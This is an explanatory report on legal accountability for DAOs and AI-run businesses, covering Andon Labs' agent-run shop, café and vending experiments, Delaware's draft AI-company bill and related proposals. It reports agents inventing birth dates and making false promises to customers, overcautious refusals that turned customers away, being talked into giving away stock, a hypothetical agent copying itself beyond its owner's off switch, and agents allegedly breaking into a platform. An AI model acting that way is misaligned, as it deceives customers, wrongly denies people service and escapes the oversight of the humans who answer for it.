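Lena can also sue the careless key holders if she can show that they owed her a duty, because none of these forms protects people from liability for their own wrongs. If members had emptied the treasury by paying themselves before she won, ordinary LLC law would generally require those who knowingly took an unlawful payout to return it to the company. But both claims depend on identifying the people involved, and a registered agent's address doesn't reveal who they are.

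Registration gives Lena a defendant, as supporters say, but it also takes away the defendants most likely to have money. That exchange is easier to defend for a holder of 50 tokens than for a professional investor that steers the DAO. Ordinary company law makes the same exchange, and lenders protect themselves by asking for guarantees. Before depositing, Lena could have checked Ferry's treasury on the blockchain and seen $40 million, but a thief could take all of it in an afternoon.

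Compulsory insurance would help a person harmed by a DAO more than another named agent would. Wyoming's DUNA act lets an association buy insurance for claims against its members and administrators. But neither Wyoming's DAO statutes nor Tennessee's require any form of DAO to carry insurance that would compensate the people it might harm, or to keep a minimum sum in reserve for them.

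## Who controls the businesses that AI agents run today?

In suing Ferry, Lena had trouble finding someone who had money and owed her a duty. A customer with a complaint against one of today's AI-run businesses would usually have an easier time. Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that tests whether AI agents can run real businesses, set up most of the well-documented ones. It signs the leases, puts up the money and employs the staff.

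### Fifteen businesses in 77 hours

Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* gives results for its newest test, in which three AI models thought up their own businesses and competed to make the most profit. According to Faisal's *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (2026), each model launched five businesses on 30 November 2026, each with $1,000. Every business had a US bank account, a debit card, web hosting and email, and its agent could start further agents to help. Andon Labs banned unsolicited sales messages and required easy refunds and delivery within 24 hours.

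All 15 businesses lost money. Together they made 12 sales and lost $2,742, and that leaves out the cost of running the models.

| Model | Sales | Average loss per business | How it handled paperwork |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0 | $89 | Refused to accept websites' terms of service for a business |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 11 | $203 | Refused to enter a false birth date |
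| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 1 | $256 | Twice entered invented birth dates |

Five businesses per model over three days is too small a sample to rank the models, and Astra came first mainly because it spent so little. All three had the same rules but behaved very differently, in ways nobody could have fully predicted from the rules alone. Astra read the delivery rule so strictly that it turned customers away. Fable sold funeral programmes and permit reports for builders, then spent more on advertising than it earned. Neon promised customers things it did not yet have.

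The paperwork matters more for accountability than the losses do. A service that asks for a date of birth is designed for human account holders. An agent doesn't have one, so either a person supplies theirs or the agent invents one, and an invented date creates a record that can't be traced to anyone. Astra's refusal to accept terms of service raises a similar problem, since acceptance is supposed to bind somebody. Astra also asked for human help 21 times, although the rules didn't allow it.

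All 12 sales came through Google's advertising service, so Google could have stopped sales by closing the advertising accounts, though it had no role in managing the businesses. Ferry DAO similarly depends on the company that hosts its website.

### A shop that an AI "owns"

Andon Labs has run two larger businesses since April. Andon Market, a gift shop in San Francisco, opened on 10 April under an agent called Luna, which runs on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. According to The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026), the founders signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, put $100,000 in a bank account, gave Luna a debit card and told it to make a profit. The rent over the lease comes to $270,000, far more than Luna was given, so the landlord is relying on the people who signed the lease to pay it.

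Luna found painters, interviewed staff, chose the stock and set the prices. It also ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and then listed them for sale. Its mistakes with the work schedule closed the shop for three days. The shop lost $13,000 in about its first two weeks. By September the $100,000 was down to $60,000, according to an SFGATE report quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

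An AI agent is not a legal person and can't own a shop, but Andon Market advertises itself as the city's first "AI-owned" boutique, and its website carries a motto signed "Luna, Owner." In a post under Luna's name, *On Running a Real Business*, the agent wrote that Andon Labs had given it "real employees, real consequences." But Luna has no savings to lose and can't go to prison. If the shop fails, Andon Labs loses its money and the clerks lose their jobs.

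In August several news outlets reported that Luna had fired a worker. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, tells a more complicated story:

1. Luna wrote an attendance policy, then lost track of it.
2. A worker arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna gave warnings and arranged extra training over several months, but went no further.
3. Andon Labs told Luna to search its memory for its own rules and assess whether the worker was still a good fit.
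4. Luna recommended dismissal.
5. People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

SFGATE's reporter complained that people have to "rubber stamp" whatever Luna decides. In this case, they also started the process. Andon Labs is the legal employer of everyone at the shop and guarantees their pay. If the worker sued, Andon Labs would be the obvious defendant, and it could not plausibly say that it had left the matter to Luna.

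The clerks have some control too. One told *IEEE Spectrum*, in an interview that Slashdot quotes, that he was almost running the store himself while the AI kept a checklist. He sometimes ignores Luna's instructions to check something in the back because he would have to leave the sales floor unattended. Luna has also repeatedly asked him to remove a built-in electrical cover that it misidentified as a loose coaster.

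### A café that can't pay for its manager

Andon Labs also signed the lease for a café in Stockholm (PYMNTS, *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*, 2026) and put an agent called Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini, in charge. Baristas make the coffee and take instructions from Mona through a messaging app. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, reports that Mona arranged the electricity, obtained permits for outdoor seating and opened accounts with bakeries' wholesalers. Fortune (2026) adds that when the café needed a barista, Mona advertised the job, screened applicants, interviewed them by phone and made the offers.

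Mona was much worse at ordering. It bought 120 eggs for a café without a stove, according to an Andon Labs passage quoted in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026). When the staff objected, it suggested using the high-speed oven, but they pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. The baristas eventually put Mona's odder purchases on a "Hall of Shame" shelf visible to customers.

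By May the café had sold about $5,700 of food and drink and spent more than $16,000 of its $21,000 budget. The Associated Press noted that much of the money went to one-time setup costs, so the early figures made the business look worse than it was. Six months later, setup costs were a less convincing explanation for the café's poor results. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit*, reported that the café made fewer than 10 sales on most days, and that on many days running Mona cost at least as much as the café took in.

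These losses give Andon Labs another form of control. It can stop paying, without having to switch Mona off or change its instructions. A business that earned enough to cover its own model bills, rent and wages would be harder to stop this way.

### The vending machines that made money

Vending machines have come closer to that point. Anthropic and Andon Labs began Project Vend in 2025 by putting an agent called Claudius in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Willison's *Project Vend* reproduces part of the agent's instructions, which told Claudius that it was the owner and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. This was a role for Claudius to play, since it could not own the machine or go bankrupt.

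Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that Claudius's shop lost money, that employees goaded Claudius into selling tungsten cubes far below cost, and that it once claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer. After the first phase, Anthropic concluded that it "would not hire Claudius."

In the second phase, which Anthropic wrote up that December, the company used newer models, gave Claudius customer-tracking software, and added machines in New York and London. Anthropic found that weeks with a loss became rare. The team also put Claudius under a second agent, an AI "CEO" called Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and discouraged giveaways. But Blockworks' *The theory and practice of AI companies* says losses may also have become rarer because customers had grown tired of pressing Claudius for discounts.

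A later test supports that doubt. Andon Labs put a similar machine in the offices of the *Wall Street Journal*, where reporters talked the agent into giving away its entire stock, and it went bankrupt. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* also lists human manipulation among the problems that remained after Project Vend became profitable.

The Neutron attacker had to buy votes to take control, but the reporters at the *Journal* only had to be persuasive. Customers of an AI-run firm can therefore gain control that the owner never meant to give them, and the owner bears the loss.

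The profits also depended on human work. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes seven machines in the offices of AI and related companies. The machines' agents made all the decisions about stock, prices and suppliers, but Andon Labs helped with ordering and restocking for a fee when an agent asked.

Most of this evidence comes from Andon Labs, which has a product to sell. In September 2026 it announced that it would let outsiders use Pion, the platform its businesses run on. But it has published its losses and described how its staff intervened, which does little to promote the idea of a firm that runs itself. According to *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由* (technews, 2026), the company also accepts that large numbers of unattended AI businesses would cause more accidents, and argues that strong automated monitoring has to come first.

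Others want to try the idea on established businesses. *This Startup Wants to Buy a Company* (Gil, 2026) describes Skyfall AI's plan to buy a small online business for up to $1 million and let its own AI run much of it, with people gradually doing less. Skyfall would own the business, so a customer or supplier would again have a company to complain to.

### A crypto fund with an AI at its head

When a DAO features an AI in its marketing, it is less clear whom to complain to. ai16z, which launched on the Solana blockchain in October 2024 and later became ElizaOS, presented itself as a venture fund led by an AI version of the investor Marc Andreessen. Its founder, the programmer Shaw Walters, raised the money through daos.fun, a service where a fund's creator also invests the money it raises. An AI leading such a fund can recommend trades, but it controls the treasury only if the creator gives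 it the means to sign transactions.

A buyer who believed the marketing could still have asked, as the SEC did about The DAO, whose efforts investors were relying on. If Walters and his colleagues chose the investments, buyers were relying on them. If the AI chose the investments, buyers were still relying on the people who built it, maintained it and decided how much it could spend.

### The points of control, one by one

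An AI-run firm has at least six points of control: its owner, the agent's instructions, the bank account, the model supplier, the computing host and the off switch. Most have a rough counterpart in a DAO.

| Point of control | What its holder can do | DAO counterpart | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Sell or close the firm, or replace the agent | Large token holders and delegates | A sole owner can act without a vote |
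| Instructions | Change the agent's goals and rules | Upgrade key | New code determines what a contract does; new instructions only influence an agent |
| Bank account | Cap, delay or refuse payments | Treasury contract and multisig | A court can order a bank to freeze an account |
| Model supplier | Withdraw the model or change its behaviour | Developers of the DAO's software | Developers can't withdraw a released contract unless they kept a key |
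| Computing host | Stop the machine that the agent runs on | Validators; the website's host | One host can stop an agent, but validators have to act together |
| Off switch | Stop the agent immediately | Pause key or security council | The firm still owes whatever the agent agreed to pay |

The bank account may be the most dependable of the six. Meow's *AI Agents Can Now Form Your Company* advertises accounts that agents can use but, by default, can't move money out of without approval. The owner sets daily caps and a limit for each payment. According to The Next Web's *Meow Technologies launches the first agentic banking platform for AI agents*, the service enforces these permissions itself and doesn't rely on the agent to police its own spending. A customer might persuade the agent to overpay, but the cap would still apply. The protection depends on the owner's judgment, though, because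 an owner in a hurry can set the cap very high.

Andon Labs holds most of these powers at its shop. It can rewrite Luna's instructions, take back the card or end the experiment. Anthropic supplies the model and could stop supplying it. At Ferry, three delegates, seven key holders and a website host each have part of the power, and a court might have to deal with all of them.

The off switch does not settle what a business owes. Stopping Luna would prevent further candle orders, but the rent and staff wages would still be due. A pause at Ferry similarly stops new loans without repaying the depositors.

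### Where the comparison fails

The biggest difference is that a smart contract runs as written, even when its code is flawed. Anyone could have found the flaw in The DAO's code before the thief used it, but nobody could have found an order for 120 eggs in Mona's instructions. This makes responsibility harder to assign where a claimant has to prove that a person intended or foresaw a particular act. The claimant might do better to argue that the owner was careless in giving the agent so much freedom. Each published mistake makes it harder for the next owner to say the agent's behavior was a surprise.

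Agents also talk to customers, which most smart contracts don't. A judge overturned Eisenberg's wire fraud conviction because prosecutors had not proved that he lied to Mango's software. When Neon promised customers something it did not have, it made a statement that a court could find false. Showing that the business misled someone would be easier than finding a person who knew the statement was untrue.

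Private records make it harder for outsiders to assign responsibility. Strangers noticed the transfers from Abracadabra's wallets within a day because anyone can read a blockchain, but the worker at Andon Market could not have looked up who prompted the dismissal. However, an agent's logs can contain the instructions people gave and the reasons the agent offered, which a blockchain usually lacks. A judge can order a known owner to produce these logs if the owner kept them. AI-run firms should therefore be required to keep them before anything goes wrong.

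Accountability is mostly easier to establish when one company owns the whole business. Claimants in the bZx and Lido cases spent years arguing about which token holders might be partners, a question that doesn't arise with a single owner. But a single owner can still put the business into a company with almost no money, and the proposed AI company laws could make that easier.

Claiming for a loss is harder when many businesses run on the same model or are split into separate legal entities. Five of the businesses in Andon Labs' test ran on the same Claude model, and thousands could. If the model has a fault, each owner may see only one small, odd loss, and the supplier may be the only one able to recognise the pattern. Meow suggests giving every new product or agent its own legal entity and bank account so that the "blast radius" of a mistake stays small. This protects the owner, but someone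 who suffers a large loss may then be able to collect only from the entity that caused it, which may have $1,000 in the bank.

An agent's speed makes harm harder to prevent but does little to hide who is responsible. Ferry takes a week to approve and carry out a payment, whereas an agent can accept an order, charge the customer and pay a supplier before anyone at the firm has read a message, so the owner has to set limits beforehand. If she sets none, that omission is evidence against her, and it is easier to attribute to one person than a DAO's failure to stop a bad proposal during a timelock.

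An owner can also run an agent on her own hardware, using a model she has downloaded. The supplier then can't cut the agent off, and no outside host can shut it down, but she can do both because she owns the machine. If a court can identify her, it can assign responsibility more easily, because she holds nearly every point of control.

If she is anonymous and the agent keeps its money in a digital wallet, there is no supplier or bank involved, and a court may have nobody to order. A victim would then be in much the same position as someone harmed by unchangeable code, except that somebody could still unplug the machine if they found it. The agent would also have to earn enough to pay for its own electricity and repairs, and on many days Mona can't cover its running costs.

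## Who would answer for a company managed by an AI agent?

A person who anonymously runs an agent on her own hardware still owns the machine. Shawn Bayern, an American law professor, has argued that a founder could remove even that owner by leaving the software in charge of a company with no members. Delaware's draft bill would let an AI agent manage a company but require the company to have exactly one member, who must keep it funded.

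### A company with nobody in it

Bayern (2014) described his route in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* and developed it in later articles. It relies on the flexibility of the limited liability company:

1. A person sets up an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. She adopts an operating agreement, the contract that governs the company, which commits the LLC to do whatever a particular program decides.
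3. She transfers the program to the LLC, so the company owns the software that directs it.
4. She resigns as a member, and nobody takes her place.

The program never becomes a legal person. But the LLC is one already, and its agreement ties it to the program's decisions.

One objection is that an LLC needs a member. Under the model statute that many states have adopted, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without one. Bayern argued that this is only a default rule, which the operating agreement can override. The lawyer Matthew Scherer replied that courts would not read the statutes to allow a company without people, and Bayern defended his reading in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (2019). A founder could also try having two LLCs own each other, so that each has a member but no human members.

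Lawyers disagree about how far existing law lets an AI agent run a company, and no court seems to have settled the question. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, recall Nay's 2023 claim that nothing in several states' law clearly prevents an AI agent from operating a company without a human in charge. Brooklyn Law School's *BLIP Clinic Explores Law in the Age of AI* (2025) is more cautious about an AI-run LLC that the school's law clinic has considered setting up to produce inventions. The LLC's viability is uncertain because rules vary between jurisdictions.

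Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, took Bayern's route seriously and was alarmed by it. In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) he argued that companies without human controllers would prosper first in crime, where they have the biggest advantage over companies run by people because prison does not deter a program. A company also lets the program trade without revealing that no person is in charge. LoPucki doubted that any one government could stop this, because states compete for registrations, companies can easily move between states, and states mostly don't know who controls the companies they register.

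His warning assumes a program that can support itself. The agents in Andon Labs' tests mostly could not, and an insolvent company with no members has nobody to put in more money. A memberless company that did make money would still do badly on three of the four parts of accountability. A claimant could find its registered agent but no owner behind it. A court could order a bank to freeze the company's account, but there would be no member for the court to command. The claimant could collect whatever the company had, but nobody would risk losing a licence or going to prison.

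### One owner and one artificial manager

Delaware's proposal began with a legislative resolution. The Delaware Artificial Intelligence Commission (2025) then formed a subcommittee to design a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial in which companies can test something while regulators relax some rules. The result was a draft dated 2 June 2026, the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026). Chapter 80 of the draft sets up the trial, and chapter 81 creates the Artificial Intelligence Company, or AIC.

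An AIC's manager must be an AI agent, which the draft defines as software that pursues predetermined goals "without routine human supervision or intervention." The agent counts as a "person" only in its role as manager. In Delaware the AIC would be the legal person, and the agent would act for it. Rhee (2024), in *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?*, thinks the law could go much further and give a self-aware AI full legal personality, so that it could serve as a director, partner or member in its own right.

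The draft closes Bayern's route for AICs. An AIC that loses its only member must dissolve, and one AIC can't be the member of another. If the agent stops working, the member must run the business itself and appoint a new agent within 30 days. But the member can be an ordinary LLC, and the draft doesn't require that people make that LLC's decisions.

Can a human being be the member? Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez describe the member as "a person or an entity," and chapter 81 does define a member as an individual or one of several kinds of Delaware company. During the trial, however, the answer appears to be no:

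- Only an "entity" can apply to join the trial, and chapter 80 excludes individuals from that term.
- The applicant itself must become the AIC's member.
- Chapter 81 is subject to chapter 80, so the stricter rule should win.

An individual who wants an AIC would therefore have to set up a company to own it. This puts two layers of limited liability between her and anyone the agent harms. The wider definition would matter if Delaware made AICs permanent and dropped the trial's rules.

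The same definition also limits who can be a customer, because an AIC may test its product only with a "counterparty," which must also be an entity. *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) introduces the proposal with Luna, the agent that manages Andon Market. Read literally, the draft would not let an AIC like Luna's sell a candle to a shopper. This restriction might be a drafting mistake, since the draft also gives customers a route to the state's consumer protection officials. If it is deliberate, it keeps the people least able to assess the risk out of the trial, but it wouldn't protect bystanders, who can be hurt by a company they never dealt with.

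### What the member must put in

The member must fund the AIC with cash or investments that can quickly be turned into cash. The company must then stay "adequately capitalized," which means it must be able to continue in business, have enough capital for its kind of business, and pay its debts on time. Its assets must also exceed its debts, including possible future ones, by more than a minimum amount, and it must hold at least that minimum in cash or similar assets. The draft leaves the minimum to Delaware's Secretary of State, so the amount is not yet known.

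The member has limited liability. If the AIC had adequate capital when the harm occurred, a claimant also can't argue that the AIC was just the member's tool, or that the member is responsible for it as an employer is for an employee. The member loses its protection if it used the AIC for fraud or a wilful violation of law, which includes conduct that the member should have known was illegal. The member is also liable if it let the AIC do business that the member knew, or should have known, was outside the AIC's stated purpose.

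If an AIC lacks enough capital, the claimant can try arguments for holding its member liable that the draft would otherwise block, but liability isn't automatic. One such argument is piercing the corporate veil, in which a judge makes owners pay because they abused the company's separate existence. Douglas Barnard and Peter Oh wrote on Columbia Law School's corporate law blog in April 2026 that this remedy is incoherent and that nobody can predict when a court will grant it.

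As under the DAO statutes, the member also remains liable for its own wrongs, such as ignoring warnings about a dangerous agent.

### A $2 million mistake

Suppose Omar owns Polar LLC, a Delaware company. Polar LLC gets permission to form Polar AIC, whose agent controls the freezers in other companies' food warehouses. The Secretary of State has set the minimum capital at $50,000. Polar AIC has $120,000 in the bank, no other assets and no debts. One Friday the agent misreads a maintenance notice and turns off a customer's freezers for the weekend, and $2 million worth of food spoils.

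The customer should find it fairly easy to win against Polar AIC. The draft presumes that an agent intended its acts and any consequences that a sensible person would have foreseen. It also presumes that the company knows whatever the agent can derive from its training, which is a great deal for a model trained on much of the internet. These presumptions would also help in a fraud case, where a claimant would otherwise struggle to show that a program meant to deceive anyone.

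Collecting the money is harder. Delaware's annual tax of $1,000 has first priority in an insolvency, so at most $119,000 remains for the customer, about six cents for each dollar it lost. That amount could shrink because an AIC must cover its member's costs in most lawsuits that arise from being the member, so Polar LLC could ask for its legal fees out of the same account.

The customer could try to hold Polar LLC liable by arguing that Polar AIC never had enough capital. On the Friday, Polar AIC's assets exceeded its debts by $120,000, well above the minimum. But it also needed sufficient capital for its business, and $120,000 seems low for a company that controls freezers holding $2 million of food. Polar LLC would answer that the state had checked and approved Polar AIC's capital. The draft does not specify how large an accident a business must be able to pay for, so a judge would have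 to decide afterwards.

The draft's capitalization duty could matter more. A member must keep adding money to keep the AIC adequately capitalized, and a creditor may enforce that duty on the company's behalf. Once Polar AIC owes $2 million, it needs more than $2.05 million in assets to meet that standard. It has $120,000, so Polar LLC would have to add more than $1.93 million, which would let Polar AIC pay the customer in full.

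Polar LLC would cite the clause on members' liability, under which a member is not liable for the company's debts "by way of contribution or otherwise" solely because it is a member. The customer could reply that Polar LLC owes the money under a separate, specific duty, which would mean little if it stopped applying whenever a company got into trouble. Both readings are plausible. If Polar LLC is right, the customer gets six cents on the dollar. If the customer is right, the AIC gives its owner less protection than an ordinary LLC, whose members generally have no duty to add money after an accident.

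The customer might win and still collect nothing, because Polar LLC may have no assets. An applicant must prove that it has adequate capital when it applies, but the continuing duty covers only the AIC's capital. Polar LLC could lawfully have taken profits out of Polar AIC in good months and passed them on to Omar, as long as enough capital stayed in Polar AIC. Unless Omar did something wrong himself, ordinary LLC law would normally protect him. The draft allows an AIC to buy insurance but doesn't require it.

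### Records and an off switch

Delaware's draft would do more to preserve evidence than to secure compensation. The agent and the member would each have to document every action they take in a signed record. The member would also have to keep the business records of the test, including all of the agent's inputs and outputs. In the freezer case, the customer's lawyers could look for the maintenance notice, the agent's response to it and any instruction from Omar. The worker whom Andon Labs dismissed had no such record to consult.

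Outsiders would see much less. The company's filing would name Polar LLC but not Omar. Records that the state obtains from participants are exempt from Delaware's freedom of information law, which Quinn says raises a large question about the proposal's transparency. Officials may share the records with other agencies, and the committee in charge must publish a final report. A customer suing the AIC could presumably ask a judge to order the company to produce its own copies, but a journalist investigating five similar accidents at five AICs could not.

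The records may also be deleted too early. A member must keep them for at least two years after leaving the trial, but when a dissolved AIC publishes a notice asking for claims, some claimants have three years to sue. Someone who sues in the third year could find that the company has lawfully deleted the evidence. Extending the retention period to match the time allowed for claims would be a simple fix.

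Before buying anything from an AIC, a customer would learn the member's name and contact details, that the test is temporary, that Delaware does not endorse it, and where to complain. The AIC also needs a registered agent that has a staffed office in the state and serves more than 50 other companies that are not AICs. This should rule out an agent set up only to receive mail for a single AI business.

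Each applicant must swear that it has the technical and operational ability to terminate its agent, both at the end of the test and earlier if the state withdraws permission. It must also describe its emergency measures, and officials must decide whether its plan is sufficient. These requirements give a court or regulator a company that can obey an order to stop, but the draft does not require anyone to test that the agent can be terminated. A member who truthfully swore to this ability a year earlier may be unable to stop an agent that has since copied itself to a computer the member doesn't control. After termination, the member must fulfil any continuing duties or find someone else to do so.

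### Who supervises the trial

A committee of ten voting members would admit companies to the trial. Four of them would be the Secretary of State, as chair, the Attorney General, the Chief Justice of Delaware's Supreme Court and the head of the state's AI commission. The governor would appoint another four, and the Secretary of State would appoint the other two. Four legislators would attend without a vote.

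The committee could exempt a participant from state laws, regulations and licensing requirements, but not from criminal or consumer protection law. An agency that enforces a rule could veto an exemption from it. Spotlight Delaware asked two people involved in the proposal which rules applicants might want to escape, and neither could say. It also asked John Mark Zeberkiewicz, the bill's principal drafter, whether an AIC could run something as risky as a small nuclear power plant. He conceded that it could, but did not believe a company would try. Banking is the only business the draft expressly rules out.

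Nobody could appeal the committee's decision to admit, reject or expel a company. The draft excludes judicial review under Delaware's administrative procedure law and adds that the decisions are not "otherwise appealable." The Secretary of State can suspend an AIC immediately and order it to dissolve on reasonable grounds, and a member who objects can appeal only to the committee that the Secretary chairs. Fast action is useful when an agent is causing harm, but barring appeals to a court also protects decisions that are too lenient. For example, a neighbour who thought the committee had waived an essential safety rule could not ask a court to restore it.

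These limits don't stop anyone from suing an AIC. Customers' disputes over a transaction would go to the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, which sits without a jury. A creditor could ask the same court to dissolve an AIC that had run short of capital. Appeals go to the state Supreme Court, whose Chief Justice might have voted to admit the company as a member of the admitting committee. He could step aside from the appeal or send someone else to the committee, but it would be simpler to give the seat to someone who isn't a judge.

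The trial would last 30 months, and each company would have up to 24 months to finish its test. The act would expire 36 months after becoming law unless legislators extended it. Some claims could still be open then, since a claimant can have three years to sue after an AIC dissolves. The draft has no clause on how the member's duties to creditors would work after the act expires, though general law often preserves claims that already exist.

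### The argument over Delaware's bill

Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State. Nay runs Norm Ai, which leads the public-private partnership developing how businesses will use AICs. They argue that AI agents will trade whether or not the law is ready, and that giving an agent a legal identity creates "a defined target to which responsibility and damages can attach." If no American state offers agents a legal identity, they expect the activity to move offshore, onto anonymous systems that no court can reach. In an earlier article, Gervais and Nay (2023) argued that AI should be subject to at least all the laws that apply to a human.

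The argument about giving claimants a target is convincing for an anonymous agent with a digital wallet, but the owner of such an agent has little reason to apply. She would have to name a company, fund it, keep records and swear that she could turn the agent off. The more likely applicants are businesses that a claimant could already identify. Spotlight Delaware reported that Patrick Callahan, the subcommittee's chair, said nobody is clearly accountable when AI agents' transactions go wrong, and gave the example of Morgan Stanley letting agents onto its stock trading platforms. But a claimant could easily find Morgan Stanley, which is a bank with an address and a great deal of money.

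Supporters have a stronger case when they describe the trial as a way to learn. Most knowledge of AI-run businesses comes from one start-up's experiments. Thirty months of complete logs, reported failures and real disputes would give legislators better evidence than they had when they passed the first DAO statutes. The value of that evidence depends on how much the committee publishes.

Zeberkiewicz told Spotlight Delaware that applicants would mainly gain a liability shield like that of any limited liability company. He also said that an AI agent could file and defend lawsuits, but under the draft he worked on, only the member may start a lawsuit in the AIC's name. That limit is sensible, since an agent that could sue at almost no cost might do so indiscriminately.

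Delaware also has a financial interest. Company taxes and fees bring the state more than $2 billion a year, about a third of its revenue, and Patibanda-Sanchez told the AI commission in June that a new type of company would be "really a huge benefit" to the state. She would chair the committee that admits AICs and would set the minimum capital they need. If the minimum is too low, victims will bear the cost, and if it is high, fewer companies will come and pay fees. LoPucki predicted that competition for registrations would weaken this kind of control. Argentina also has a 2026 proposal for AI-run companies, so founders may eventually be able to choose between governments.

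Critics disagree about what is wrong with the shield. Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, told the *Financial Times* that it looked excessively generous and that nobody had sufficiently justified it (TechSpot, *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies*, 2026). Jenkins reports in *Alternative Entities* (2026) that the law professor Ann Lipton doubts an AIC would provide the protection its supporters intend. Jenkins asks why anyone would want to protect the owners of Skynet, the murderous computer system in the *Terminator* films.

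Both professors' criticisms can be right because the draft contradicts itself. If a court in the freezer case enforced the clause on members' liability, Baker's complaint would be hard to answer, since Polar LLC could keep its earlier profits while the customer lost almost $1.9 million. If the court enforced the duty to add capital, owners would lose their liability shield when they most needed it. Well-advised owners would then run their agents inside ordinary LLCs, and few would take part in Delaware's trial program. The legislature should openly choose one of these results before the bill advances.

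On 26 October 2026 James Comer, the Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Delaware's governor asking for documents about safety assessments and the industry's involvement. The title of his announcement, carried by Targeted News Service, mentions the plan's "Potential for Harm, Lack of Transparency". TechSpot reports that he warned the inquiry could lead to a federal law restricting what states do with AI, and that the governor's office was reviewing his letter.

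Comer will soon lose control of the inquiry to Robert Garcia, a Democrat and the committee's incoming chair, who plans to investigate people close to the president (Sprunt, 2026, *House Democrat warns 13 Trump allies to save their records*). Garcia could continue the Delaware inquiry, but Comer's letter doesn't require him to.

As of 19 November, nobody had introduced the bill. A legislator on the subcommittee expects the General Assembly to consider it in 2027. Because the bill creates a tax, it will need votes from three-fifths of the members of each house. The text may change a good deal before then.

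### A named person, a register or a lawsuit

Hoel and Aguirre argue in a December 2026 paper on machine corporations that every company should have a responsible human. Delaware's draft requires an individual to be the state's point of contact and lets the member appoint an individual to act for it, but neither answers for what the agent does. In the freezer case, a responsible human would give the customer and the judge a person to deal with as well as two companies.

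How much it helps to require a company to name a responsible person depends on the powers and duties attached to the role. A business could pay someone a small fee for the use of their name, and without a password or savings, that person couldn't stop the agent or compensate anyone. The Bahamas' rule for DAOs has a similar weakness, because the responsible person may have no key to the treasury. The requirement would be much stronger if the law also gave the named person the power to stop the agent and penalized them for failing to use it.

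*How to Count AIs* (2026) addresses the earlier problem of identifying which AI acted. One agent can start ten others, run on the same model as a thousand more, and disappear when its task is done. The paper proposes attributing an AI's actions to a registered company called an "A-corp". A customer would not need to know which of 50 copies turned off the freezers if all 50 were working for one registered company. But registering a company doesn't give it money to pay claims. If an owner could register a separate A-corp for each customer, she could shield most of her assets from each claim.

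California changed the rules of lawsuits instead of creating a new type of company. Under AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't argue in its defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The claimant still has to prove the rest of the case, and the defendant can still argue that it took reasonable care, that nobody could have foreseen the harm, or that something else caused it.

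AB 316 would not necessarily make Polar LLC liable to the freezer customer. If the warehouse were in California, Polar LLC could not plead that the agent had acted on its own, but it could still plead that the debt belonged to Polar AIC, a separate company. Delaware's draft applies Delaware law to a member's liability for an AIC's debts, and a California judge would have to decide whether to follow that rule.

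The customer might do better to sue the model's developer, which probably has more money than Polar. The customer would then have to show what the developer did wrong, which is difficult when nobody can point to a faulty line of code. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* suggests that courts borrow the malfunction doctrine from product liability law, which lets a court infer a defect from the way a product failed, even if the claimant can't identify the defective part. This would help most when the model failed in a way that a properly made model never should, and less when Polar had given a sound model the wrong instructions.

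California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over a July incident in which the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to the *Los Angeles Times*, the state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. OpenAI both built and deployed the agents, so the state doesn't have to choose between a developer and an owner. If Polar had used an OpenAI model, the two companies could each have blamed the other. No court has yet decided whether OpenAI is liable.

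The table compares these approaches on the four parts of accountability.

| Approach | Identification | Command | Payment | Punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayern's memberless LLC | Registered agent, but no owner | No member to order | Company's assets | Company can lose its assets |
| Delaware's AIC | Member and registered agent | Member must be able to stop the agent | Company's capital; duty to add more is unclear | Dissolution; member liable for fraud or wilful lawbreaking |
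| A responsible human | A named person | Works if the person can stop the agent | No new money unless the person must pay | Works if the law attaches a penalty |
| A-corp | Register connects the AI's acts to a company | Depends on who can stop the AI | Depends on the company's assets | Company can lose its assets |
| AB 316 | Claimant must find the developer or user | Courts' ordinary powers | Defendant's own assets | Damages, if the claimant proves the rest |
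| California's suit against OpenAI | Developer already known | Court can order a company that controls its agents | Developer's assets | Depends on the outcome |

Delaware could make it more likely that victims are paid without waiting for a better theory of liability. The committee may attach conditions to any approval, so it could require an applicant to insure against the largest accident its agent could plausibly cause. Polar would need coverage for at least the value of the food in the largest warehouse it serves. An insurer would have to estimate how likely the agent was to turn off the wrong freezer, and would want to see the off switch work before selling the policy.
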